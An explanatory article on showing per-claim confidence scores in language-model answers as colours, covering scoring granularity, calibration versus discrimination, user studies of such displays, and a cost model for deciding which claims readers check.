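# Color-coded confidence in language model answers: showing how sure a model is of each claim, and whether it helps users

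## What it means to colour a model's claims by confidence

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write answers in which true and false statements look the same. Confidence colouring is a proposed display method in which software gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is correct, and shades the words to match. The shading might be green for scores near 1 and red for scores near 0, and the wording doesn't change. If the scores are reasonably accurate, the colours help the reader decide what to check.

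*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its scoring method with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". Only the year is wrong, since Curie won her physics prize in 1903. In a coloured version, "Polish physicist" and "the Nobel Prize" would be green and "1901" red. A reader who needs the date can look it up and accept the rest, whereas a reader of the uncoloured sentence has to check, trust or reject all of it. Colouring saves more checking in longer answers. In one of the longer answers scored in *SPANUQ*, a biography of the actor John Derek, a statement about his career got a confidence of 0.97, while his birth name, birth date and parentage, which the model had made up, got 0.06, 0.11 and 0.05.

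Plain prose offers no such guide, partly because readers tend to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. This made some sense before language models, when polished writing took education and editing, so the people who could produce it more often knew their subject. But a language model can easily write about an invented date as smoothly as a famous one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the fluency trap in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They had 81 people rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). With only the text to go on, participants gave fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the true text in this condition was always about quantum computing, while the fabrications were about silk or matcha. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly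 found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

### Tokens, spans and whole answers

A claim is a piece of an answer that can be true or false by itself, such as that Curie won the prize in 1901. A span is the stretch of text in which the claim appears, here "1901", and an interface can colour it. Designers also have to choose the granularity, which is the size of the unit that gets a score. The Curie sentence looks quite different at each size.

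The smallest unit that can be coloured is the token, a word or word fragment. A language model produces text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Because the model already computes these probabilities, the simplest display colours each token by the probability it had. In the Curie sentence, this gives scores to "was" and "a", which make no claim on their own, and a middling score to "physicist", which is correct but was not the most predictable continuation. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Visualizing LLMs response uncertainty* (2024) describes a notebook that colours tokens in this way. In its examples, GPT-4 completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.99995 and, when asked for the best food in one word, produced "pizza" at 0.73. Since no food is factually the best, the 0.73 reflects only how strongly the model favours that word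 over other foods.

This problem also affects questions that have answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans pointed out in 2022 that token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so a claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing. For example, "Born in 1879 in Ulm" is true of Albert Einstein but is an improbable string of words. A token display is therefore likely to raise false alarms over names and dates like these. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found that scores built on individual token probabilities flag too much across 17 models.

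A single score for the whole answer, even a perfectly accurate one, can't help a reader choose between the claims in it, because every claim gets the same number. In an example from Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, the Curie sentence as a whole has an uncertainty of 0.52, which is a confidence of 0.48 (1 minus uncertainty). A reader can tell from this that something may be wrong, but not where. Their scores for individual spans, also converted to confidence, are 0.92 for "Polish physicist", 0.88 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.19 for "1901".

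Colouring spans of text still requires deciding how long each span should be. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tried colouring by phrase and by term in *Highlight All the Phrases*. In their phrase version, one wrong term lowered the score of the entire phrase. If only the year were wrong in "won the Nobel Prize in 1901", the whole phrase would turn red, whereas the term version would mark only the year.

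### Calibration and discrimination

The confidence scores given to claims can be good or bad in two separate ways, and much of the disagreement about confidence colouring comes from confusing the two.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the claims it scores 0.8 should be correct. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. Claims are grouped into bins by score, and each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average score and the share of its claims that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

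Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct claims above wrong ones. Researchers often report it as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows two ways of scoring a hypothetical answer with ten claims, six true and four false. It also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between a claim's score and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), where lower is better.

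| Scoring | Six true claims | Four false claims | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Inflated | 0.95 each | 0.85 each | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

The constant scores are perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the claims scored 0.60 are true. But they are useless for deciding what to check, because all ten claims are the same shade of amber. The inflated scores separate true claims from false ones perfectly, yet a reader who takes them at face value sees ten green claims, including four scored 85% that are all false. The constant scores do slightly better on the Brier score, which combines calibration with how well the scores separate true claims from false ones.

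Someone with a batch of checked answers could correct the inflated scores by learning that 0.85 from this source means "probably false" and colouring it red. No relabelling can correct the constant scores, because they don't distinguish one claim from another. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for choosing among the claims in one answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with a constant 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and urge researchers to put measures of discrimination ahead of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) lean towards calibration in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They note that AUROC stays the same if a model inflates all its confidences by an equal amount, and regard it as less useful in deployment for that reason. They have a point when a reader must decide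 whether to check anything at all, since a ranking always puts some claim last, even in an answer with no errors.

Real models show milder forms of both mismatches. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence a model states when asked, the agreement among its repeated answers, and a signal from its internal workings. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, though the set of questions differed somewhat for each signal. But agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how far the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite combination in several open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. Their scores ranked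 errors well but were badly calibrated, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

Developers publish little that lets outsiders judge either property for the models people use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### What the colour stands for

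A green span could mean that the claim is likely to be true, that the model is confident in it, or that a document supports it. Interfaces that look alike can use green for different meanings, and a sensible reader would respond differently to each.

Most people would want the colour to show the probability that the claim is true. Lin and colleagues, who trained GPT-3 to attach statements such as "90% confidence" to its answers, illustrate this meaning with a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work. That person is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". Scores can be read this way only if someone has compared them with answers known to be right or wrong, as Lin and colleagues did with elementary arithmetic.

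Often the quantity underneath is the model's agreement with itself. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, for instance, train their scorer on labels that they obtain by having the model answer each prompt twenty more times. For every claim in the original answer they count the new answers that support it and those that contradict it, leave out those that do not mention it, and compute

uncertainty = contradicting ÷ (supporting + contradicting).

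The calculation uses no outside source. If eighteen answers take a position on a date and nine contradict it, the label is 0.5, whatever the true date is. The paper warns that the label does not measure factuality. When people looked up 2,000 of the spans, 8.6% of the claims with low uncertainty were false, and 22.3% of those with high uncertainty were true.

Yona and colleagues argue that self-agreement is worth showing in its own right. They propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They consider this goal achievable because the output has to match only the model's internal state, whereas guaranteeing truth would require it to match the world. They accept that some confident claims will be wrong.

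Colouring claims by self-agreement can hide serious errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested two versions of the model Llama 3 on a medical question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, shuffling the order of the multiple-choice options. One version changed its answer with the order. The other kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. A display of self-agreement would warn readers about the first model but colour the second one's dangerous answer green. The paper concludes that existing techniques for detecting false output mostly detect inconsistency. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary from sample to sample become much rarer, while errors that recur in every sample stay as common or become more so. If that still holds, self-agreement will miss a growing share of the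 remaining mistakes.

The third possibility is agreement with a source. Do and colleagues coloured text from red to green by a factuality score, defined as truthfulness with respect to a document that everyone takes as correct. In their experiment, the document was an edited Wikipedia text about Beyoncé. Such a score does not use the language model's own confidence. A feature of Google's Gemini assistant worked similarly, but with web search in place of a fixed document. According to the October 2024 version of Google's help page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found either content likely to differ or nothing relevant, so readers could not tell these very different cases apart by colour. By October 2026 the help page, by then titled *View related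 sources from Gemini Apps*, described source links and no colours.

A source score is only as reliable as the source. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that web searches can return plenty of support for a popular misconception. Conversely, few pages confirm accurate information when it is new.

A reader looking at a green date needs to know what the green stands for. If it stands for a tested probability, the reader can weigh that probability against the harm an error would do. If it stands for self-agreement, asking the same model again is of little use, because it will most likely repeat itself, and only an outside source can expose the error. If it stands for a match with a web page, the reader needs to open the page and judge whether it is reliable. Uncoloured text needs the same care. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues worry that someone who sees a few highlighted spans will assume the rest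 has been checked when it hasn't, and they advise designers to avoid any visual convention that suggests otherwise.

Whether to colour claims depends on two questions. First, can each claim be given a score that separates false claims from true ones within a single answer, at a practical cost for a chat product? Second, do people who see these scores as colours catch more errors, and waste less effort on correct claims, than people who read the plain text?

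## The designs people have proposed and how users rate them

In *From ChatGPT to FactGPT*, Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2023) ran workshops in which everyday users designed features to warn them of a chatbot's mistakes, then asked machine-learning experts whether the features could be built. According to a summary by Do and colleagues, the users wanted a percentage or a rating of high, medium or low, with visual aids such as coloured underlines to distinguish true claims from false ones. The experts liked many of the ideas but thought them hard to build.

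Confidence colouring is close to what those users asked for, but designers still have to decide how much text each colour covers, from a word to a paragraph, and whether to colour text that seems reliable green or leave it plain. They also have to decide whether to show the score as a number, and whether clicking a coloured span opens a source, an explanation or nothing.

### Choices in a coloured display

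Some designs colour each token separately. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes one for people who audit language models, with five tiers of colour that start at dark green for a probability of 0.8 or more. Pointing at a token shows its exact log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) and the model's other candidate tokens. These candidates help the reader tell whether a middling score reflects uncertainty about the wording or about the fact, which the score alone doesn't show. For example, "scientist" and "researcher" as alternatives to "physicist" suggest that only the wording was uncertain, while "1903" and "1911" as alternatives to "1901" suggest doubt about the fact. The reader has to make this comparison word by word, which is reasonable for an auditor but too much for someone with a question about a medicine.

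In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to highlight whatever they doubted in long answers. The participants highlighted single dates, sentences and whole paragraphs, as well as statements that didn't seem to fit together. One noticed that an answer gave 1054 as the year something was observed and 1968 as the year it was first detected. Colouring each claim separately would miss this kind of problem, since either date might get a high score on its own. The interface that Mei and colleagues then built therefore also marks passages whose parts appear to conflict.

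The choice of unit also limits the choice of scoring method. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares scores for whole answers, relations and tokens, and uses a different scoring method and different graphics for each. If readers do better with one unit in such a comparison, the reason may be the scoring method or the graphics.

Designers disagree most about whether to mark everything or only the doubtful parts. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a critique of chat interfaces for data analysis, argues that uncertainty markers should appear only when confidence crosses a meaningful threshold, with details on hover, because showing confidence for every element makes a screen tiring to read. Some of the twelve readers in the U-Lens study also wanted only some parts marked. One suggested starting with the parts that scored below 30 or 40, and another wanted to set the cut-off themselves.

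The drawback is that unmarked text then looks as if someone had checked it, a misunderstanding that Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn about. This does seem to happen. One person who tried U-Lens said that if a factual error sat in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Colouring everything removes this ambiguity, but it also puts green on any false claim the model is highly confident about. It isn't obvious which is worse, though readers may scrutinise a false sentence less in green than they normally would in plain text.

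Designs also differ in how they help readers check marked text. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) underlined only quotations, in green, yellow or red according to how closely the words matched the source document. Clicking a quotation opened the document at the quoted passage, so the reader could check it in seconds. U-Lens opens a card that names the doubtful point, suggests how it might be wrong and recommends a next step, such as a web search. The card gives hypotheses rather than evidence, so the reader still has to check the point.

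Mei and colleagues had 18 people, aged 18 to 26, use U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants rated the overall help they got at 5.69 out of 7 with U-Lens and 3.08 with the labels. One complained that a low-confidence label on a sentence doesn't show what exactly is in doubt. U-Lens marks smaller spans and adds a ranked list of things to check and explanatory cards, so the ratings don't show which of these features people valued. The study also had no plain-text version for comparison.

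### HILL, an early prototype

The workshop ideas led to *HILL* (Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier working tools. The researchers spread 17 features over three mock-ups of ChatGPT and watched nine people, aged 22 to 59, try the mock-ups while thinking aloud. Afterwards the testers repeatedly chose the best and the worst feature from small sets. A feature's score was the number of times it was chosen as best minus the number of times it was chosen as worst.

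For confidence in the whole answer, a percentage scored 7 points, a coloured "HIGH" label scored 6, and a grey label of the same kind scored −21. The gap between the labels is large enough to suggest that people want the colour, although the labels appeared in different mock-ups on different topics. Marking uncertain passages in colour scored 14. Hedged wording, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", scored −17, and two testers overlooked it.

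A slider for setting the minimum confidence scored highest, with 17 points. Five of the nine testers put it among their favourite features, though some of them regarded it as a toy. The team left it out of the working tool because they couldn't see how to implement it. Several testers mistook the underlines for links, and one thought the red ones marked a typing error.

The working tool sends the user's question to a 2023 version of ChatGPT, then sends the same model four further requests: web addresses that support the answer, ratings of political slant and paid content, a list of errors and subjective statements, and a rating of the answer's accuracy from 0 to 100. The interface highlights the suspected errors in the text and shows an overall confidence score, with buttons that open the sources and explanations.

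The model's rating of its own answer and the number of suspected errors make up 80% of the HILL score. The rest comes from the ratings for slant and paid content and from the number of working links. A link counts if the page loads, even if the page doesn't support the answer. So a HILL score of 80 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the answer is true.

Users rated HILL well in a survey of 17 people. Their agreement that the product's validity was high was 6.00 out of 7 for HILL and 4.82 for ChatGPT, and 16 agreed that HILL made it easier to check supposed facts. But when Leiser and colleagues put 128 test questions to the tool, it marked errors in only 24 of the 38 wrong answers, and also in 28 of the 90 right ones. An answer with marked errors was therefore more likely to be right than wrong. The average confidence score was almost the same for right answers (83.8) and wrong ones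 (82.4).

HILL is a small example built on a model that is now far out of date, but it shows that people can rate a confidence display highly even when its scores are almost uninformative. Leiser and colleagues noted that their respondents had become less critical of statements presented as facts, and would be more vulnerable whenever the tool missed an error.

### Six designs compared at IBM

Do and colleagues made the most careful comparison of coloured designs, in two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Participants saw a question, an answer and a source text, and rated different ways of marking the answer.

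The first experiment used a question about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. The answer was a single sentence that swapped the years of two films, called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary, and listed Foxxy Cleopatra, Beyoncé's character in that film, as a co-star. About half of the answer was false. The source text appeared beside it on the screen. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, includes the answer.

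Participants first saw the answer in plain text, then in six marked versions, which applied each of three designs to phrases and to terms. The first design coloured the background of all the text on a scale from red (a factuality score of 0) to green (1). The second coloured only text that scored below 0.5. The third printed the score next to each piece of text and added a coloured underline. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to determine the answer's accuracy and how much they trusted the AI system that generated it.

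Each participant in the replication saw either a medical question or a human-resources question. The table gives the average ratings. An asterisk indicates a difference from plain text with p < .05, meaning a gap at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the confidence marking had no effect.

| Design | Trust, Beyoncé | Ease, Beyoncé | Trust, replication | Ease, replication | Average rank, replication (1 = best of 7) |
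|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 4.29 | 2.75 | 4.81 | 5.14 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31* | 4.74* | 3.67* | 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Phrases below 0.5 coloured | 3.22* | 4.53 | 3.38* | 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Score on each phrase | 3.21* | 4.38 | 3.55* | 4.51 | 3.56 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62* | 4.72* | 3.34* | 4.23* | 3.94 |
| Terms below 0.5 coloured | 3.49* | 4.88* | 3.18* | 4.44 | 4.02 |
| Score on each term | 3.54* | 4.32 | 2.94 | 3.57* | 5.16 |

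In the Beyoncé experiment, 53% of participants preferred marking by phrase and 27% preferred marking by term. When participants in the replication ranked all seven versions, colouring every phrase ranked higher than each of the others by a statistically significant margin. Plain text ranked near the bottom, level with printing a number on every term.

Some of these preferences seem to conflict. The testers of HILL liked a percentage at least as much as a coloured label, whereas the IBM employees found numbers the hardest of the marks to use. This is probably because HILL's testers saw one number for the whole answer, while the IBM employees saw one on every phrase or term. Similarly, the U-Lens readers who wanted to see the doubtful parts first were reading long answers, and colouring everything is easier to like when the answer is only one sentence long.

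#### Did colouring make checking easier?

Do and colleagues say that participants found it easier to check the answer when every phrase had a colour. In the Beyoncé experiment, participants rated this design 4.74 for ease, against 4.29 for plain text (p = .03). In the replication, the ratings were 5.03 and 4.81, a gap that could well be due to chance (p = .27).

Even the Beyoncé result (p = .03) is weaker than it looks, because the analysis compared six designs with plain text, and with six comparisons there is a fair chance that at least one p-value will fall below .05 by luck. A common correction lowers the threshold to about .008, which the Beyoncé result doesn't meet. Only the design that coloured terms below 0.5 meets it (p = .003), and that design scored lower than plain text in the replication.

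Another problem is that plain text always came first, so participants had already read the answer and its source by the time they rated the colours. This alone could have made checking feel easier. Coloured phrases may have a small benefit, since the results of both experiments favour them, but the experiments don't establish one. For coloured terms, the results of the replication favour plain text.

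Xu and colleagues found no clear benefit either. They had 26 creative professionals edit film and story ideas with an AI assistant, once with coloured quotations and once with plain ones. Ratings for ease of verification were 5.38 with colours and 5.19 without (p = .67). Participants hovered over citations about six times as often in the coloured version, but the quotations themselves responded to the pointer in that version, while only the numbered citation badges did in the plain one.

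#### Why did trust rise?

Trust went up under all six designs in the Beyoncé experiment and under five in the replication. This is odd because the colours showed that about half of the Beyoncé answer was false.

Do and colleagues interpret the change in trust as people adjusting to the evidence. They split participants by how accurate each had rated the plain answer. Most had rated it 4 or less out of 7 (87 people in the Beyoncé experiment and 91 in the replication), and their trust rose when the colours marked the errors. The few who had thought the answer accurate (17 and 13 people) lost trust. On this view, both responses were sensible, because a system that flags its own false statements deserves more trust than one that doesn't, and people who had overlooked the errors had been trusting it too much.

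The less comfortable interpretation is that visible signs of checking increase users' trust whether or not they help anyone check. The 2024 report contains some evidence for this. The same participants also rated two designs that linked the answer to its source without scoring its truth, one with reference numbers and one with highlighting in the source text. Their trust rose to 3.40 with reference numbers and 3.23 with highlighting, about as much as with coloured phrases, but their ratings for ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81 with both designs.

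The split into two groups is inconclusive, because some of the pattern would appear even if the colours had no effect. Ratings are noisy, so people who start unusually high tend to give lower ratings when asked again, and people who start unusually low tend to give higher ones. Trust also never rose above 3.67, which is below the middle of the scale. Participants had moved from strong distrust to milder distrust, which doesn't suggest gullibility.

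In the study by Xu and colleagues, trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11, and at least some of that trust was justified. The researchers reviewed the 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, most of them invented or attributed to the wrong source. They didn't review the green ones, so it isn't known how many errors the colours missed.

A single trust rating can't show which of these accounts is right, because it combines trust in the text with trust in a system that comes with warnings. A good display would lower trust in the red claims and raise it in the green ones, and one rating for the whole system can't measure those changes separately.

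#### What the ratings leave out

The scores in these experiments were better than those a chat product could offer. The researchers wrote the scores for the Beyoncé answer by hand. For the replication, they edited errors into a correct answer and used software to measure how similar each phrase or term was to the original, which only works when the correct answer is already known. A real display would colour some true claims red and some false ones green, and Do and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes could erode users' trust.

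Participants also had the source text in front of them. They could check a date marked red against the correct date a few lines away, so the colours could add little except speed. Chatbot users usually have no source text to check. Because the colours would be their only guide, they could help these users more, but could also do more harm when they are wrong.

Participants also didn't have to make any decisions using the answers. They rated the accuracy of the plain answer but never rated it again with the colours on, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a red phrase helped anyone catch an error or a green one led anyone to miss one. Every answer also contained errors, so we don't know how people treat an answer that is entirely green. The ratings are good evidence of which designs IBM employees like, but weak evidence of whether those designs would help them.

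### What people take "confidence" to mean

The IBM participants received an explanation of the score before they saw any colours, but ordinary chatbot users might not get one or might not read it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups in which a chatbot answered a medical question and showed its confidence with a label, a percentage or its choice of words. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant.

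Some users took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had "double-checked" and that they therefore didn't need to check again. Several switched between meanings during one interview.

These differences affect how carefully people check an answer. Suppose an answer about a medicine is labeled "85% confident". A person who reads this as a probability expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong. If the label means the share of the answer that is accurate, this answer contains mistakes, and the reader should look for them. If it means the share taken from a source, it doesn't measure whether the source is right. A person who believes the system has already checked the answer won't check it themselves.

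Colouring individual claims should prevent some of this confusion, since readers are unlikely to think a red date means that 20% of the date is accurate. One interviewee proposed something similar unprompted, with the less certain parts in bold and a request to fact-check them. But readers could still believe that the system has already checked a coloured claim, and green may well encourage that belief. The finding comes from eight young people, and respondents to the larger survey that followed weren't asked what they thought confidence meant, so we don't know how common the misreading is.

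Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though a few found them vague without an explanation of how they were produced. Interviewees found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but tolerable. One said that high confidence in a wrong answer would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. This suggests that designers who have to choose should mark too much text red rather than too little, though people soon learn to ignore red if there is too much of it.

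Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, asking how important it would be to know when the chatbot was not confident. The share who considered it important was highest for health and medical advice (79%), legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%). It fell to 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. People most want this information on topics where a mistake would do them the most harm, which is a point in favour of showing confidence on some topics and not on others.

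Nearly everyone in the survey reported checking answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources or seeing what other people had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common checks. Asking for one takes more effort than saying in a survey that a warning would be important. Still, the low figure doesn't show that people would ignore colours that appeared without their asking. They may never have thought of asking a chatbot how confident it is, or they may doubt that it can judge its own answers.

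The interviewees were more interested in sources than in confidence scores. Many wanted to know what a score was based on, and they preferred source information that unfolds within the chat to a pop-up window. HILL's testers agreed, giving the fold-out list of sources 12 points and the pop-up −2. But some of the interviewees admitted that they often wouldn't bother to click on the sources. Warren and colleagues then tested confidence labels and sources on 5,151 people and found only small effects on first impressions.

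### Clutter and colour blindness

A display that works on one sentence can become unreadable on a full page. The Beyoncé answer had 10 coloured terms, while the medical answer in the replication had 17 and the human-resources answer had 39. Do and colleagues think the larger number of coloured terms may be why colouring seemed to help in the first experiment and hinder in the replication. One participant found that the numbers in coloured bubbles made the text hard to read. The longer answers also had a smaller share of wrong terms, among other differences, so the number of marks is a plausible but unproven explanation.

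Users in other studies reported similar problems. In the study by Xu and colleagues, ratings of information overload rose from 2.15 to 2.88 out of 7 when the quotations had colours, a difference just short of significance (p = .066), and one participant described the quotations as "a big wall of text". Eight of the 18 people who compared U-Lens with sentence labels found its explanations too long or repetitive. Six worried that they would lose track of an answer by jumping between marked points, or that they would skip unmarked text.

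The usual remedy is to show less. Do and colleagues suggest colouring larger units of text in longer answers, and letting users switch the marks off or hide those on accurate terms. U-Lens has a slider for the cut-off and a setting for shorter explanations. Each of these brings back some of the problem with partial marking, because the more a display hides, the more text readers may wrongly assume was checked. A visible note that unmarked text is unchecked would take little space, but people may stop noticing it, and HILL's testers saw little use in a pop-up reminder that chatbots make mistakes.

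A more basic limitation of colour is that some readers can't rely on it. Red and green are the natural choice because everyone knows them from traffic lights, and a participant in the study by Xu and colleagues was "slightly obsessed" with the scheme for that reason. But people with the most common kinds of colour blindness have trouble telling the two apart, so they might think every claim had much the same score. People using a screen reader would miss the scores unless the software also put them into words.

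Do and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scale is not ideal for colour-blind users, and recommend different end colours or added shading for wider use, but they tested neither. The study by Xu and colleagues doesn't show how well colour coding works for colour-blind users, because none of its 26 participants reported a colour vision deficiency. A scale that runs from light to dark in a single colour would avoid the confusion between red and green, but would lose the familiar meaning of those colours. Adding a second signal is difficult because users have already responded poorly to the obvious candidates: numbers on every term clutter the text, and underlines look like links. A small warning symbol on the lowest-scoring claims would add less clutter than either, since most claims wouldn't need one.

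## The arithmetic of deciding which claims to check

A reader who sees a date shaded at 0.7 still has to decide whether to look it up. That depends on the score, how long the check takes, and how much trouble a wrong date would cause. Simple arithmetic shows how to weigh these factors, and when even perfect scores would not help the reader.

### The checking rule

Let p be the confidence in a claim, taken as the probability that it is correct, and let L be the loss from acting on the claim if it is wrong. A check costs c and has a chance d of finding an error that is there. Someone who accepts the claim unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Someone who checks it pays c and still suffers the loss if the claim is wrong and the check misses the error, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

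(1 − p) × L × d > c.

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. Equivalently, the reader should check any claim whose confidence is below 1 − c ÷ (L × d).

Suppose an answer contains ten claims with calibrated scores: six at 0.99, two at 0.95, one at 0.7 and one at 0.4. A check takes 2 minutes and always finds an error, and acting on an error wastes 20 minutes. Checking a claim then saves time on average only if its score is below 0.9, so only the claims at 0.7 and 0.4 should be checked. The answer contains 1.06 errors on average (6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.05 + 0.3 + 0.6), so checking nothing wastes an average of 21.2 minutes. Checking everything takes 20 minutes. Checking only the two doubtful claims takes 4 minutes and leaves 0.16 expected errors, which waste another 3.2 minutes on average, for a total of 7.2 minutes.

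Without scores, the reader's only choices are to check every claim, for a total of 20 minutes, or none, for a total of 21.2. The scores save 12.8 minutes over the better of these. If a check catches only 80% of errors (d = 0.8), the scores save 10.4 minutes. Checking the two doubtful claims then brings the total to 10.8 minutes, compared with 21.2 for checking nothing and 24.2 for checking everything.

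The time a check takes varies a lot. In *HoT* (2025), people took about 47 seconds to judge a whole highlighted answer to a maths or reading question, and the relevant facts were in the question itself. At 47 seconds a check, the threshold in the example rises to 0.96, so the two claims at 0.95 become worth checking too. Tracking down a court ruling could take half an hour, and then even the claim at 0.4 would not be worth checking.

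Readers can also choose between kinds of check. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies this choice for software, which can use verifiers that need few resources but make mistakes, or one that needs more but is always right. A person might glance at search results for 30 seconds and catch half of all errors, or spend 2 minutes and catch them all. If a missed error would waste 20 minutes, the glance is the best choice when the chance of error is between 5% and 15%, and the full check is best above that.

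Sometimes the best choice is to drop the claim. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people reading AI-generated content, who can accept, verify or discard each item. A reader who discards a claim loses whatever it would have been worth if true. If the claim at 0.4 is a passing detail worth 3 minutes to the reader, dropping it loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes a check takes.

The rule treats claims as separate, but some claims support others. If an answer gets a drug's dose per kilogram wrong, the daily dose calculated from it will be wrong too, so L is larger for the first figure. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled this problem for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In their model, one wrong step makes every later step wrong, and a user who checks late has to search back for the mistake and wait while the agent redoes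 the work. An algorithm places the checks where they minimise the user's expected time. In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, this schedule cut task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The experiment didn't include a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway, so the benefit may come mostly from checking earlier rather than from using the probabilities.

### How the stakes change the value of a score

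The table keeps the ten claims and the 2-minute check, and changes only the loss from an error. All figures are expected minutes.

| Loss per error | Check nothing | Check everything | Check by score | Claims checked by score | Saved by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 20 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 20 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 21.2 | 20 | 7.2 | 2 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 106 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 6.0 |
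| 300 | 318 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

If an error wastes 3 minutes, even the claim at 0.4 isn't worth checking. If it wastes more than 200 minutes, even the claims at 0.99 are worth checking. In both cases the reader treats every claim the same way, so the scores make no difference. The scores save the most time when an error wastes about 19 minutes, because checking everything and checking nothing then use up the same amount of time, and a reader without scores can't save any by choosing one over the other.

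This is a problem for confidence colouring, because people most want to know a chatbot's confidence on medical and legal questions, where the stakes are highest. Someone about to take a medicine should arguably check every claim that affects the dose, whatever its colour. High stakes make the scores useless only if the reader has time to check every claim, as the table assumes. The scores are very valuable to a reader in a hurry. Suppose an error would waste 300 minutes and the reader has only 8 minutes for checking. Checking the four lowest-scoring claims leaves an expected loss of 18 minutes, compared with 191 for checking four at random.

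No fixed cut-off between red and green suits everyone, because the threshold depends on the reader's stakes and time. This is a good reason to offer the slider that HILL's testers liked, which would let users set the threshold themselves. Many people already adjust their checking to the situation. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants reported checking selectively, 38% always and 11% never, and the stakes were among the factors that influenced whether they checked.

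### What overconfident scores do

Suppose the model understates its uncertainty tenfold, so that the ten claims show scores of 0.999, 0.995, 0.97 and 0.94 when the true probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4. Every score is above the threshold of 0.9, so a reader who applies the threshold checks nothing. The reader expects to lose about 2 minutes but loses 21.2 on average.

The order of the claims hasn't changed, though, so a reader who ignores the numbers and checks the two lowest-scoring claims still loses only 7.2 minutes. The ranking doesn't show where to stop. Someone with 4 minutes to spare doesn't need a stopping point, and someone with more time can work up from the lowest score until the checks stop finding errors.

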